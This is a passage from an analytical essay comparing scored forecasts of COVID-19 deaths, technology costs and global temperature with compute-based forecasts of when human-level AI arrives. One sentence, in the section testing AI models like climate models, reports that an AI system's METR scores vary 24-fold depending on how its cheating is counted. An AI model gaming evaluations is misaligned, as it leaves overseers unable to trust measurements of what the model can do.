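Epidemiologists responded to this uncertainty by collecting forecasts in one place and scoring them. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Teams submitted probabilities each week, and the Hub combined them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. By May 2022 the Hub held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

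Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 of these models on their forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks and 55 places. Their score penalises a forecast for wide intervals and for outcomes that fall outside them. They compared every model with a baseline that forecasts the same number of deaths for next week as for last week. The table gives a selection of the results.

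| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Outcomes inside the 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 59% | 25% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |

Eighteen of the 28 models had less error than the baseline. Models with good central estimates could still be poorly calibrated. IHME's newer model had a fifth less error than the baseline, but outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals 41% of the time. Only three of the other 27 models came closer to 95% coverage than the baseline did.

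The ensemble was rarely the best forecast for any one week and place, but it was in the top half more than three-quarters of the time and was the only forecast to beat the baseline everywhere. Adding data on people's movements or on demography did not reliably improve accuracy. The best models included some that represented transmission and others that mostly extended past patterns.

Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one, and three to four times as high at 20 weeks for the two teams that forecast that far ahead in every state. Most of the extra error came from forecasts that were too low, because the models underestimated the chance of another wave. The baseline got worse even faster, so the better models were more useful relative to it at four weeks than at one. Eleven models beat it at one week, and 19 did at four.

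Forecasts were less accurate than these averages suggest in the weeks that mattered most to hospitals. The models generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In some waves, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Case forecasts were worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals.

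*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* rates the models less favorably than Cramer and colleagues do. About two-thirds of them had more error than a baseline that assumed no change, and ensembles did no better than other approaches. But this evaluation scored single-number forecasts of cases, while Cramer and colleagues scored probabilistic forecasts of deaths. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so forecasters can partly predict them from recent case counts.

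In the harsher evaluation, two-thirds of the models did worse than a forecast of no change, but only a third did worse than a straight line through recent cases. Extending the latest trend during the pandemic must therefore have produced more error than assuming no change.

### Scenarios for the longer term

Governments also needed to plan further ahead than four weeks, for example when ordering vaccines. The Forecast Hub had asked for unconditional forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but Cramer and colleagues found that most teams made assumptions about both. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that behaviour would change. Such assumptions can obviously fail when policy changes unexpectedly, as the title of Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues' *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* (2023) indicates.

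The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, made the assumptions explicit. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the organisers usually varied two factors in each round, such as the vaccination rate and the arrival of a new variant, and several teams projected what would follow over 3 to 24 months. Climate scientists use emissions scenarios in a similar way.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) scored the results in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. They found that each scenario's assumptions stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant made them outdated. While the assumptions held, the intervals of the combined projection contained about as many outcomes as they should. The models could therefore be reliable for months, as long as nothing important happened that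 their users had left out of the assumptions.

This two-part scoring would also suit AI forecasts. The comparison of Cotra's growth rates with data to 2025 was the first part for her report. The second part would be to check whether AI systems became transformative at the effective compute her model required. Nobody can do that yet, whereas an epidemic modeller can score both parts within the year.

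### Did COVID-19 forecasting fail?

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, argued that epidemic forecasting had a doubtful record even before the pandemic. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, results that changed greatly with small changes in the inputs, and little past evidence on how well interventions work. They also blamed forecasters' lack of transparency, gaps in expertise and groupthink. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the International Institute of Forecasters' summary of the debate, adds that Ioannidis thought the forecasts had been too pessimistic and wanted more reliable information before governments made decisions costing billions.

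Ioannidis wanted better forecasts to guide decisions, but Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, thought that waiting for them was itself the mistake. He argued that rare, enormous outcomes dominate the average size of a pandemic, so a single number is the wrong thing to ask for, however good the data. Governments, he thought, should act on the risk of the worst outcomes before anybody can forecast them.

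A post on a statistics blog at Columbia University replied to both with a one-word correction in its title, *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. Later evaluations support that correction. The Hub's ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline over a year and a half, so forecasting did not fail completely. The charge of pessimism also doesn't fit the Hub's forecasts of deaths, since Cramer and colleagues found that the models lost more points for predicting too few deaths than for predicting too many. However, their evaluation began only in late April 2020, so it doesn't cover the early forecasts that Ioannidis and colleagues had in mind.

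In another reply to critics, *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* argues that the enormous early projected death tolls were worst cases, calculated on the explicit assumption that nobody intervened. A dire prediction can frighten people into staying at home, which reduces infections and makes the prediction look wrong. This is a fair defence of a modeller who stated the assumption clearly. But it can excuse any forecast that turned out too high, so it should count only if there is separate evidence that people changed their behaviour, and that they did so after the forecast. Liberia fails the second condition because its Ebola epidemic peaked in mid-September, before the forecast.

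Ioannidis and colleagues were right that epidemic forecasts are sensitive to their inputs, as Castro's results for Spain confirm. Better data and more transparency would help with many of their other complaints, but would not make a turning point predictable.

### What carries over to compute

Epidemiologists have most of what AI forecasters lack. They have learned from many earlier outbreaks how diseases spread, and they can estimate an infectious period by observing patients. Human-level AI has never been built, so AI forecasters have no earlier examples from which to estimate its training requirement. Epidemiologists also predict future cases from past cases, whereas compute-based forecasters have to infer ability from FLOP. Even with these advantages, and with rival teams checking one another every week, epidemiologists' forecasts became much less accurate within a month.

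A forecast of AI need not fail as quickly as a forecast of an epidemic. The growth of an epidemic depends on the daily behaviour of millions of people, who can change it in a week, and it slows as fewer people are left to infect. Training compute depends on chips and data centres that companies order and build over years. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, the compute of the largest known training runs doubled almost eleven times, and Cotra's figure for 2025 was about 20% too low. The CDC's projection for January 2015 covered only about seven and a half doublings and was 29 times too high. Compute has grown far more steadily, but one good result from one forecaster is a short record compared with the half a million predictions that Cramer and colleagues scored.

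Steady growth so far is little help in predicting when growth will end, and the epidemic results apply more directly to that question. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI's time horizons failed within months, as expected of a curve fitted before the inflection point has clearly passed. For the same reason, a few slow months don't prove that AI is levelling off. Castro and colleagues' result depends on a threshold between two kinds of growth, and nobody has shown that AI has one. But the AI 2027 forecasters' choice between equal and shrinking doubling times has a similar effect, because small differences that the data can't yet settle lead to very different dates.

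A turning point in growth can also make predicted dates badly wrong. If Liberia's cases had kept doubling every 20 days, an error of a factor of 29 would have moved the date of any given total by only about three months. But the growth stopped, and the country never came near the projected total. Similarly, an error in the estimated training requirement for human-level AI changes the predicted date little while compute grows quickly, but if that growth stalls before the requirement is met, the date may be wrong by decades.

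People's reactions to a forecast are harder to allow for with AI than with a disease. A frightening epidemic forecast usually reduces infections, so a modeller knows the direction of the effect, and nine of the models in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation used data on people's movements. A forecast that human-level AI is close may attract investment and bring the date forward, or it may persuade governments to restrict training and push it back. If restrictions follow and the date passes without such a system, the forecaster can say, as CDC did, that the forecast's condition was not met. That defence is credible only if the forecaster stated a measurable condition in advance, such as a minimum yearly growth in training compute.

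## Technology cost curves and climate projections: extrapolations that have been scored

Researchers have scored extrapolations of solar panel prices and the Earth's surface temperature over periods of up to forty years. Both change much more slowly than epidemics, for which forecasts fail within weeks because people change their behaviour and the growth trend changes. The results on technology costs apply directly to one part of a compute-based forecast, the price of computing. AI forecasters can also borrow a method from climate research for telling whether a projection failed because its model was wrong or because its inputs were.

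### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use his name for a broader claim, that the cost of a technology changes by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost today × exp(μt)

If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves in seven years.

Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in the 1930s, tied cost to experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage whenever cumulative production doubles:

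cost = B × X⁻ʷ

Here X is the total amount produced so far, and B and w are constants. If w is one third, each doubling of X cuts the cost by 21%.

The two laws have different implications for policy because under Moore's law costs fall with time regardless of production, whereas under Wright's law they fall only if manufacturers keep making the product. In practice the laws are hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Moore's law becomes Wright's law with w = −μ/g. For example, a technology whose cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year while cumulative production grows at 0.30 fits both laws equally well.

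Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested these laws and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. For each year in a series, they fitted every law to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Their accuracy was similar because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

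Nagy and colleagues tested a law that combined Wright's and Moore's. It fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the main comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, which is also a risk for any AI forecast with many adjustable inputs.

### Why the errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large the errors of a Moore's law forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a steady amount, μ, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so a shortage that raises the cost this year also raises the expected cost in every later year.

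Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes in cost, averages them to estimate μ, and extends that trend for t years from the latest cost. If the shocks are independent, the forecast error has two sources:

- **Future shocks.** Each of the next t years adds a shock with variance K². The variances of independent shocks add up, giving tK².
- **Error in the trend.** The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies this average by t, which multiplies its variance by t² and gives t²K²/m.

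The first depends only on future shocks and the second only on past ones, so they are independent and their variances add:

error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

With m = 10, the bracket is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 at five years and 30 + 90 = 120 at thirty. The variance is therefore 16 times as large at thirty years, and the standard deviation four times as large. Future shocks cause two thirds of the variance at five years, but error in the estimated trend causes three quarters of it at thirty. The two contributions are equal when t = m, so when a forecast extends a trend for more years than the data cover, most of the variance comes from error in the estimated trend.

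This formula lets researchers pool results from different products. A 30% error may be large for milk and small for computer memory, but dividing each error by the error size the formula predicts puts them on one scale. If the theory is right, the rescaled errors for every technology and horizon should follow the same known distribution.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon about as fast as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was roughly twice the predicted size.

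### The correction for correlated shocks

They explained the excess by supposing that shocks are correlated. In the corrected model, part of each year's shock is repeated in the next:

yearly change = μ + v + θ × (last year's v)

Here v is a fresh random shock with variance σ², and θ is the share that carries over. The error variance becomes

σ² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m)]

When θ is zero, this is the same as the simpler formula. Farmer and Lafond used θ = 0.63, which means a shock eventually moves the cost by 1.63 times its initial size. With m = 10 and the same yearly volatility K, the correction makes the standard deviation about a third larger at long horizons. The error grows only slightly faster, with the standard deviation at thirty years 4.1 times that at five years instead of four times.

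The table applies this to a forecast based on ten yearly changes, with K = 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels. A factor of 2.2 means the 95% interval runs from the central forecast divided by 2.2 to that forecast multiplied by 2.2.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 21 |
| 30 | 25 | 76 |

With the correction, the rescaled errors closely followed the predicted distribution. This good result is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to make the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series instead, they got 0.25, which their own tests rejected. They therefore fitted the overall size of the errors, and predicted only how the errors grow with the forecast horizon and the shape of their distribution.

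Farmer and Lafond also chose technologies with hindsight, using each full series to decide whether a technology was improving. A forecaster partway through the series could not have done this. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 technologies they left out. Leaving out such cases probably makes trends look more dependable than they are. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

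### How later forecasts have done

In 2013, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt, and Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. For 2023, their formula gives a central price of about $0.30 per watt, with a 95% interval from $0.07 to $1.29. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at $260 per kilowatt, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. The central forecast was close, but the interval was so wide that the price was unlikely to fall outside it.

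Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, ran a broader test, comparing forecasts for six energy technologies, made as of several past years, with actual costs in 2019. Forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws had more accurate medians than experts' forecasts, and their intervals contained the actual cost more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Way points out in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, that the comparison covers at most ten years.

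Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than forecast over long horizons, and Meng and colleagues found that it was faster than forecast over short ones, so forecasters have no obvious correction to apply.

Experts may be more useful when they don't have to estimate costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much it must be adapted to each site. Researchers then match those ratings to the rates at which similar technologies became cheaper. In a 2024 check on wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%.

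Baumgärtner and Farmer say that actual costs have typically stayed within the 95% intervals of forecasts made with the Farmer–Lafond method. But Farmer helped to develop the method and co-wrote Nagy and colleagues' paper. Meng and colleagues' paper comes closest to an outside check, though one of its co-authors, Way, was at the Oxford Martin School, like Farmer. More tests by people with no connection to the method would be welcome.

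Wind power shows how a well-measured trend can slow down without anything unusual happening. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. Suppose each makes up half the total. The total falls by 2% in the first year, but more slowly after that, because turbines become a smaller share of it. After 50 years it would be at 57% of its starting value, whereas extending the initial 2% rate would give 36%. For solar power, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind electricity to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour, but expect solar to reach about $8 by 2050.

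AI forecasts that extend a single measure of progress could have a similar problem. METR found AI systems weaker at research judgement than at programming, and an average of the two can rise quickly for years before the slower-improving skill limits it.

### Error bars for the price of compute

The 53 technologies include transistors, computer memory and hard disks, whose prices fell by roughly 36% to 44% a year over periods of 20 to 38 years. This directly supports extrapolating the price of computing and attaching error bars to the result.

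Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by 30% a year, which would multiply it by about 14 in ten years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, and their fitted line gives a volatility, K, of about 0.22 for this rate. If the trend is estimated from ten yearly changes and shocks are correlated, the 95% interval for the ten-year forecast runs from almost no improvement to about 180-fold.

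That interval extends a factor of 13 either side of the central forecast. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, an error that large moves the arrival date by only about 1.6 years. Price is one of the best-tested inputs to a compute-based forecast, and errors in it have a limited effect on the date as long as the other inputs keep growing.

Falling prices account for only a small part of the recent growth in training compute. According to rates Crox took from Epoch AI, spending on the largest training runs grew 2.6-fold a year and compute per dollar grew 1.35-fold. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing therefore contributed about a quarter of the combined growth, and larger budgets contributed the rest. Farmer and Lafond tested only unit costs, not budgets, and warned from exploratory work that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. There is an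 obvious reason to expect the same of AI spending, since it cannot outgrow the economy for long.

If spending does slow, Moore's and Wright's laws will also give different price forecasts. Baumgärtner and Farmer describe the same situation in energy. At present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Moore's law puts solar electricity at $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law, with slower production growth, gives $12 to $15. For AI chips, Wright's law would likewise predict that prices will fall more slowly if orders drop. Moore's law would not, although it may have held partly because chipmakers treated it as a target.

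Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, derived an error formula for Wright's law and tested it on 51 products. When production grows at a constant rate, the formula is identical to the one for Moore's law. But their backtests used actual later production, which no forecaster would have known at the time. The results therefore measure how well Wright's law predicts cost from production, and leave out the error in forecasting production itself. A forecast of when a product will reach a given cost needs to include both errors.

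Forecasts of algorithmic progress could be scored like price forecasts, because the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is comparable to a unit price. However, none of the 53 technologies was an algorithm, and existing estimates disagree even about the past rate of progress.

Farmer and Lafond also tested how much history a forecaster should use. Errors fell as they lengthened the window from 4 years to 16, the longest in the main comparison, so using all the data worked best for technology costs. This gives some reason to prefer METR's trend since 2019 to its faster trend since 2024. The reason is weak because METR's trends measure time horizons rather than costs, and recent progress has been faster than the longer trend predicted.

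These backtests show that forecasters can estimate roughly what a FLOP will cost in 2035, with realistic error bars. None of them tests predictions of a system's abilities from its compute, so they don't show whether forecasters can estimate how many FLOP a human-level system needs.

### Fifty years of climate projections

Climate scientists make a comparable step, from greenhouse gases to temperature, and have published temperature projections since 1970. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. They also examined a projection from 2007 but left it out of the main count because ten years of data were too little to judge it well.

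A climate modeller must first assume how much people will emit. These emissions determine the radiative forcing, which is the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, in watts per square metre. The model then calculates how much the forcing warms the surface. The modeller can't use physics to predict what people will burn in thirty years, so a projection can be wrong even if the model correctly calculates the warming from the assumed emissions.

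Hausfather and colleagues first compared projected and observed warming directly. Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent with observations, meaning the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Four showed too much warming and three too little.

They then divided the warming by the increase in forcing from human activity. To express the result in degrees, they multiplied it by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide:

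implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing)

A model that warms by 0.5°C when forcing rises by one watt per square metre has an implied warming of 1.85°C. The researchers calculated this figure for each model and the real climate, without rerunning the old models. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The 1988 projections by James Hansen and colleagues show why the adjustment matters. Their Scenario B, which they thought perhaps the most plausible of three, overestimated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario rose 27% faster than it actually did, mainly because they expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to adjust for this leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. On a logarithmic scale, a little over half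 of the error in warming came from the error in forcing.

The adjustment doesn't help every projection. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 by both measures. The table gives some of the scores.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
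| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Manabe's projection looks worse after the adjustment because two errors had cancelled out. Several models of the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere responds to forcing at once, ignoring the time oceans take to absorb heat, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the temperatures came out about right. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls the accuracy of even Sawyer's projection, which did well by both measures, "somewhat fortuitous". A correct forecast is weaker evidence for a model when nobody has checked the inputs separately, which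 is also a reason for caution about Cotra's nearly correct figure for training compute in 2025.

Dividing warming by forcing works only if forcing changes fairly smoothly. In Scenario C, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000 but the oceans keep warming for a while, so the ratio comes out too high.

The UN's climate panel (IPCC) has since repeated the comparison for a selection of these projections. Its *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* plots them alongside a newer temperature record, both over time and against forcing. It takes the projections from Hausfather and colleagues, so it is not a fully independent evaluation.

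Wrong inputs also explain much of a long-running failure in energy forecasting. Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate, used to badly overestimate the future cost of renewables. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 such models and found that 85% of the solar scenarios still had costs above the median of those forecasts. Many of these scenarios started from a solar price that was already too high, and most of the difference disappeared once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected it. Outdated prices are easy to correct, yet *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections used in energy planning are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

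### The same test for an AI model

The growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models were input errors, like methane in Hansen's. The next step is to check whether their models would have been right with the correct inputs. Climate scientists could check this before carbon dioxide doubled because their models predict some warming for every increase in forcing. To allow the same check, an AI model would need to predict how much ability should rise with each increase in effective compute.

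Cotra's model doesn't do this, as Barnett and Besiroglu objected. Davidson's model is easier to test because it gives a compute requirement for each level of automation. To test it, somebody would have to measure the share of tasks that AI can readily automate as compute grows. Crox could only guess at that share.

Whitfill and colleagues' γ, which relates growth in the time horizon to growth in effective compute, is AI's closest equivalent to warming per unit of forcing. They estimate it at 0.45. Between April 2025 and February 2026, METR's horizons doubled about every four months, a rate of eightfold a year. If effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, as Alexander reported, γ in that period was log 8 ÷ log 10.7, or 0.88. For γ to have been 0.45, effective compute would have had to grow about a hundredfold a year.

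When an AI forecast fails, nobody can currently tell whether the model or its input was wrong. Researchers can count physical compute, but they estimate algorithmic progress largely from how well AI systems perform. Testing the model against performance is then circular, because performance was also used to estimate the input. Climate scientists, by contrast, can estimate forcing from measured gas concentrations, without using the temperature record they want to explain.

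Whitfill and colleagues' check on two families of open models avoids the circularity, because algorithmic progress does not affect comparisons between models that share their training methods. The test is sound, but it covers only the methods used in those families, not those of the next generation.

The test also needs an agreed measure of ability. Hausfather and colleagues used five temperature records that mix sea and air temperatures, and noted that this lowers the measured trend by about 7% compared with air temperatures alone. METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 24, depending on how its cheating is scored. When the measure of ability is that uncertain, even a bad model of the link between compute and ability could pass the test.

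### Climate models and the AI 2027 dispute

The comparison with climate also came up in the argument over the *AI 2027* timelines model. The model's makers had defended its superexponential curve partly by analogy with people, and one critic objected that people are not language models. The critic asked readers to imagine climate researchers who assumed that the effect of carbon would suddenly multiply in 2028 because something like that might be happening on Jupiter.

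Lifland replied that climate is fundamentally easier to model quantitatively than the arrival of human-level AI, and that even climate experts seem to disagree about some parameters. He preferred publishing intuitive estimates in a model, where others can see them, to giving a date with a vague justification. Another participant doubted that such intuitions deserve much trust, because forecasters get little feedback on this subject.

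Lifland is right about climate, as the results above show. Climate modellers know much of the physics, can measure the inputs separately, and get a new temperature reading every year. AI forecasters lack these advantages, which is a reason for wider intervals, but they should still show which assumptions produce the date. The critic wanted the assumptions that most affect the result to come first, with tests of how far the date moves when they change. Hansen and colleagues did something similar in 1988 by publishing three emissions scenarios side by side, which let others later trace much of the error to methane and halocarbons. Lifland accepted that the superexponential assumption could have been more prominent.

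## Forecasts by surveyed experts and tournament forecasters

Most published dates for human-level AI are personal opinions. Researchers have collected these opinions from old books and articles, surveys and a forecasting tournament. A compute model is worth building only if it predicts AI progress better than these forecasters do.

### Ninety-five old predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance if the prediction stated a probability, and the median answer of a survey. If a prediction covered only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used its date unchanged.

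The predictions differed widely, often by fifty years. A little over a third put AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. They found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

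They had expected poor results because experts judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. AI forecasters get almost no such feedback. They also criticised forecasts based on Moore's law, which treat AI as the product of steady work. That assumption is reasonable only if AI needs no new insights, and many forecasters never argue for this.

The database includes Moravec and Kurzweil, so it isn't a clean record of judgement made without compute models.

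### An error in the spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. That label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Moravec, Kurzweil and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that AI Impacts could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

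Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' fields. Among people working on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everybody else, although the numbers in each group are small. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, the median date since 2000 was 2033 for researchers working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who expect general AI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, and this selection may explain the earlier date as much as their expertise does.

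The comparison with failed predictions has a different problem, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an example much like the following. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed, including all three 10-year predictions. These make up half the failures but only a third of the total, even though the mix of short and long predictions stayed the same. If failed predictions look like the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the mix probably did change.

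Predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away, which suggests that forecasters were not responding much to events. But AI Impacts warns against reading too much into this. A person waiting for a bus that comes at random should expect the same wait after ten minutes as at the start, and a forecaster with no better information could reasonably keep predicting the same wait for human-level AI.

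The common claim that early forecasters were too optimistic also rests on few people. The cleaned dataset has only six predictions from before 1980, all with timelines shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 of his colleagues, and their median answer was fifty years, or the 2020s. His form apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so that figure is rough. Still, people who volunteer predictions in public seem to be more optimistic than those who answer surveys. AI Impacts estimates the difference at around a decade.

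### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better source because its questions had fixed wording and resolution dates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on existential risks (such as AI and pandemics) and 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments on world politics. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts.

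Some of the tournament's questions were similar to inputs in Cotra's model, but the organisers did not ask about her biological anchors. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left Cotra's training requirement unchanged.

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
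| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better methods halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

With the most aggressive inputs from the superforecasters' 90% range, the median date is about 2065, and with the most conservative it falls after 2100. Slow growth in spending delays the date the most. Some of the other differences come from the wording of the questions. For example, participants forecast the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

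The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, but this did little to bring the forecast date forward. Cotra limits the total gain from better methods, so a faster rate mainly means reaching the limit sooner. Their forecasts of algorithmic progress also covered only image recognition.

Hadshar reports that the same forecasters' inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model give a median date of 2065 for the superforecasters and 2052 for the experts, compared with 2036 from Epoch AI's own inputs. Switching to this model moves the superforecasters' implied date by 25 years. Different assumptions about spending growth are again the largest cause of the gap with Epoch AI, which assumed growth of 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%.

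Most of the teams' reasons for forecasting low spending were sensible at the time. Many participants started from the cost of current projects and multiplied it by a modest factor. They noted that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that cheaper chips might offset the demand for bigger models. One team took DeepMind's Chinchilla results to mean that text was running short, and inferred that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly 35 times Chinchilla's compute.

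Combining the median forecasts shows how low they were. Spending of $35 million that doubles every 8.4 years reaches about $300 million in 2050, which would buy 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the price the forecasters expected by then. If compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, the largest training run would pass that total in 2027.

### Why their own dates were later still

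Participants thought transformative AI was much less likely by 2070 than Cotra's and Epoch AI's models imply when run with the participants' own inputs. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35% and Epoch AI's gives 53%. The experts gave it a 16% chance, compared with 65% when Epoch AI's model uses their inputs.

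Part of the gap arises because the survey defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. For AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070, still far below either model's estimate. Hadshar writes that participants would probably have rejected the models' assumptions, particularly Cotra's training requirement.

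The survey answers are not very consistent. The superforecasters' median chance of 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the later deadline includes the earlier one. The experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. These look like quick answers to unfamiliar questions, and they should be given less weight than the main forecasts, which followed months of discussion.

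### The questions that have resolved

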